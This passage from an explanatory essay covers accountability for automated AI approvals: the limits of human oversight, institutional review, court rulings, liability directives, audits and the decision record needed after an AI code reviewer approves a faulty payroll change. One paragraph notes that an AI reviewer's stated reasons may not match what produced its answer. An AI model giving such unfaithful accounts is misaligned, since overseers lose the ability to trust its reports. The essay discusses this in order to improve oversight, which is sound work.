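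The evidence against human oversight doesn't show that it is impossible. A person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone but still do better than the person alone, which may be the relevant comparison for an organisation that now relies on people. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. They also describe oversight at several levels. One person might correct individual results as they appear, while another watches for patterns over weeks and has the system retrained. Most of the evidence against oversight concerns people correcting individual results.

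The second flaw is more serious for accountability, because a human signature can protect a bad system even when the signer is conscientious. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission decided to withdraw in 2025, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. But Wilson and colleagues point out that it excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore have made itself harder to sue by adding a person to the process, however little that person did.

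### Whether institutional oversight escapes the problem

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could use the system.

The fully automated findings of Michigan's fraud system were wrong 93% of the time. If the agency had first had to test the system on fifty old cases and publish the results, an error rate anywhere near that would have been obvious before anybody lost wages.

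The requirement would be just as demanding for people who favour human approval. A company that relied on developers to stop dangerous commands would have to show that developers do stop them, and the best available figure is that Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The company could run a better study with careful reviewers, but it couldn't assume the result.

Institutional review largely avoids the fatigue that weakens individual review, because a committee examines one system over several months instead of a request every few seconds. It doesn't prevent superficial approval. Elected representatives may lack the expertise to question a 200-page technical report, and most of the people who have read it closely may work for the agency or its supplier. Their approval could also give a flawed system more legitimacy than a clerk's signature would, because the agency could say that the public had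 agreed to it.

The system may also change after approval. AI suppliers release new models every few months, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. It would help if each approval covered one version and lapsed when the error rate exceeded a published limit. The Cerebras agreement similarly requires the parties to meet if too many relevant documents are missed.

Governments have tried parts of this approach. In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it. But the agencies do the assessments themselves, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements with a written explanation. San Francisco has gone further on democratic approval by requiring its elected supervisors to approve police surveillance technology. In 2024 the city's voters loosened the rule so that police could use new technology for up to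 a year before seeking approval. As a result, the public may be reviewing a system that is already in use and hard to remove.

Green wrote about government, but a private company has no electorate to answer to. A regulator, a large customer or an insurer could demand the same evidence from the payroll company. Each would look mainly at its own risks, so somebody would still need to ask about the risks to the warehouse workers.

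### When a company blames its AI

Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that treat their software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline negligent and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. It reasoned that the airline was responsible for its website, and that the chatbot was part of the website. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

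California has written a similar principle into law. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't itself make the defendant liable, and it leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If the workers sued the payroll company there, it couldn't argue that the AI reviewer had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that it had tested the reviewer properly and couldn't have foreseen the failure.

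The company that supplies the AI may be sued along with the company that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that he could sue Workday as an agent of those employers. She warned that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern age". She didn't decide whether the software had discriminated.

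Victims can usually find an organisation to sue, just as courts can find a lawyer to sanction when a brief contains invented cases. Their claims are more likely to fail because they can't prove carelessness, can't show what the system did, or have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The last reason alone may stop a worker who has lost $35 from suing.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

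An organisation can assign responsibility for automated approvals without requiring a signature on each one. It can name an owner for the system, accept or be given liability regardless of fault, or submit to independent audits with published error rates.

| | Explanation | Blame | Payment | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Can explain the policy | Only if the owner acted unreasonably | Rarely | Yes, if the owner can suspend the system |
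| Liability regardless of fault | Not necessarily | No | Yes, for the losses covered | Indirectly, because repeated harm is expensive |
| Independent audit | Shows how often the system fails, not why it failed once | May provide evidence | No | Only if somebody acts on the findings |

Since 2016, UK banks have had to identify the senior manager responsible for each important area, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that a new computer system was ready without obtaining enough evidence, and the bank's move to that system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's claims about accuracy without testing them could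 be making the same mistake.

Naming an owner for the system is more specific than executive certification, where the signer vouches for a whole programme. It can still fail in the way Elish describes, but at a more senior level, if the owner has neither the budget to test the system nor the authority to turn it off. It also doesn't compensate anyone. The manager's fine didn't go to TSB's customers, whom the bank paid separately.

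Liability regardless of fault does get some victims compensated. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release, which partly answers Matthias. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective.

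The directive's main weakness is that it doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. It covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. The warehouse workers couldn't use it to recover their overdraft fees, and someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank couldn't use it either. Those are the typical harms of automated approval in offices. Claimants must also usually prove a defect, and an automated reviewer that misses 5% of faults may not count as defective if every competing product misses 10%.

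The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a working rule for audits. The largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. All but the smallest platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of the software they use to moderate content. The first reports in a standard format were due in early 2026.

However, the platforms choose their auditors and calculate their own error rates, which depend heavily on the method used. Suppose software wrongly removes 50,000 of a million posts, and a tenth of the affected users appeal and win. A platform that counts only successful appeals would report an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%. Randomly sampling the removed posts, as lawyers sample discarded documents, would avoid this undercount.

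An audit rule also needs somebody to enforce it. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of some hiring software, with a published summary. The rule applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, so an employer can decide that its software isn't covered because a person makes the final choice. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors had found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

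### The record an automated approval needs

Owners, courts and auditors all need to know what the system did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the decision to its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The minimum record for a single automated approval is shorter, and the table lists the entries that the payroll company should have kept.

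| Field | Entry in the payroll case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The nine-line change, its description, the test results and every document the reviewer read | Whether the reviewer had the information it needed |
| System version | The exact model, its instructions and its settings | Whether anyone had tested this version |
| Rule applied | "Changes under 50 lines may merge without a person, except in listed files", with the policy's date | Whether the approval was within the limits |
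| Result | Approved at 18:42, with the reviewer's stated reasons and a note that no person read the change | What took effect, and when |
| Owner | The manager responsible on that date, with authority to suspend the reviewer | Who must explain the policy and change it |
| Route of appeal | A contact for employers and workers, a deadline for replying and a person able to resend wages | Who can put the harm right |

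With this record, an investigator can often narrow down what went wrong. If the reviewer never received the bank's specification for its codes, the company gave it too little information. If it had the specification and missed the conflict, the model made the error. If the payments files should have been on the list of exceptions, the owner needs to explain why they weren't. Without the record, people can shift blame among the company, the model and the owner, and nobody can prove them wrong.

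The AI reviewer's stated reasons may be unreliable, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what produced its answer. Rerunning the same version on the same inputs is a better test. If it approves the faulty change 98 times out of 100, it consistently misses this fault and has probably approved similar ones elsewhere. If it does so only 3 times out of 100, the company was mostly unlucky and might reduce the risk by running each review twice. The investigator can also add the missing specification and see whether the answer changes. These tests are impossible once the supplier has withdrawn the model, so a company should ask how long each version will remain available.

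The company also has to keep its records long enough to investigate problems that are found late. Once the relevant duties apply, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That would be enough to investigate a missed payday, which 4,000 people would notice at once, but a security hole can stay hidden for years. The engineers whose changes the system approves shouldn't be able to edit the log, and the company may need to store personal data separately so that it can delete names and bank details without losing the rest.

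Companies are most likely to neglect the route of appeal because it mainly helps outsiders, while the other fields help their own engineers. The workers don't know that an AI reviewer exists and will never see its log. Their employer needs to know whom to call at the payroll company, and the person who takes the call needs the authority to resend wages and refund a $35 fee without first establishing who was to blame.
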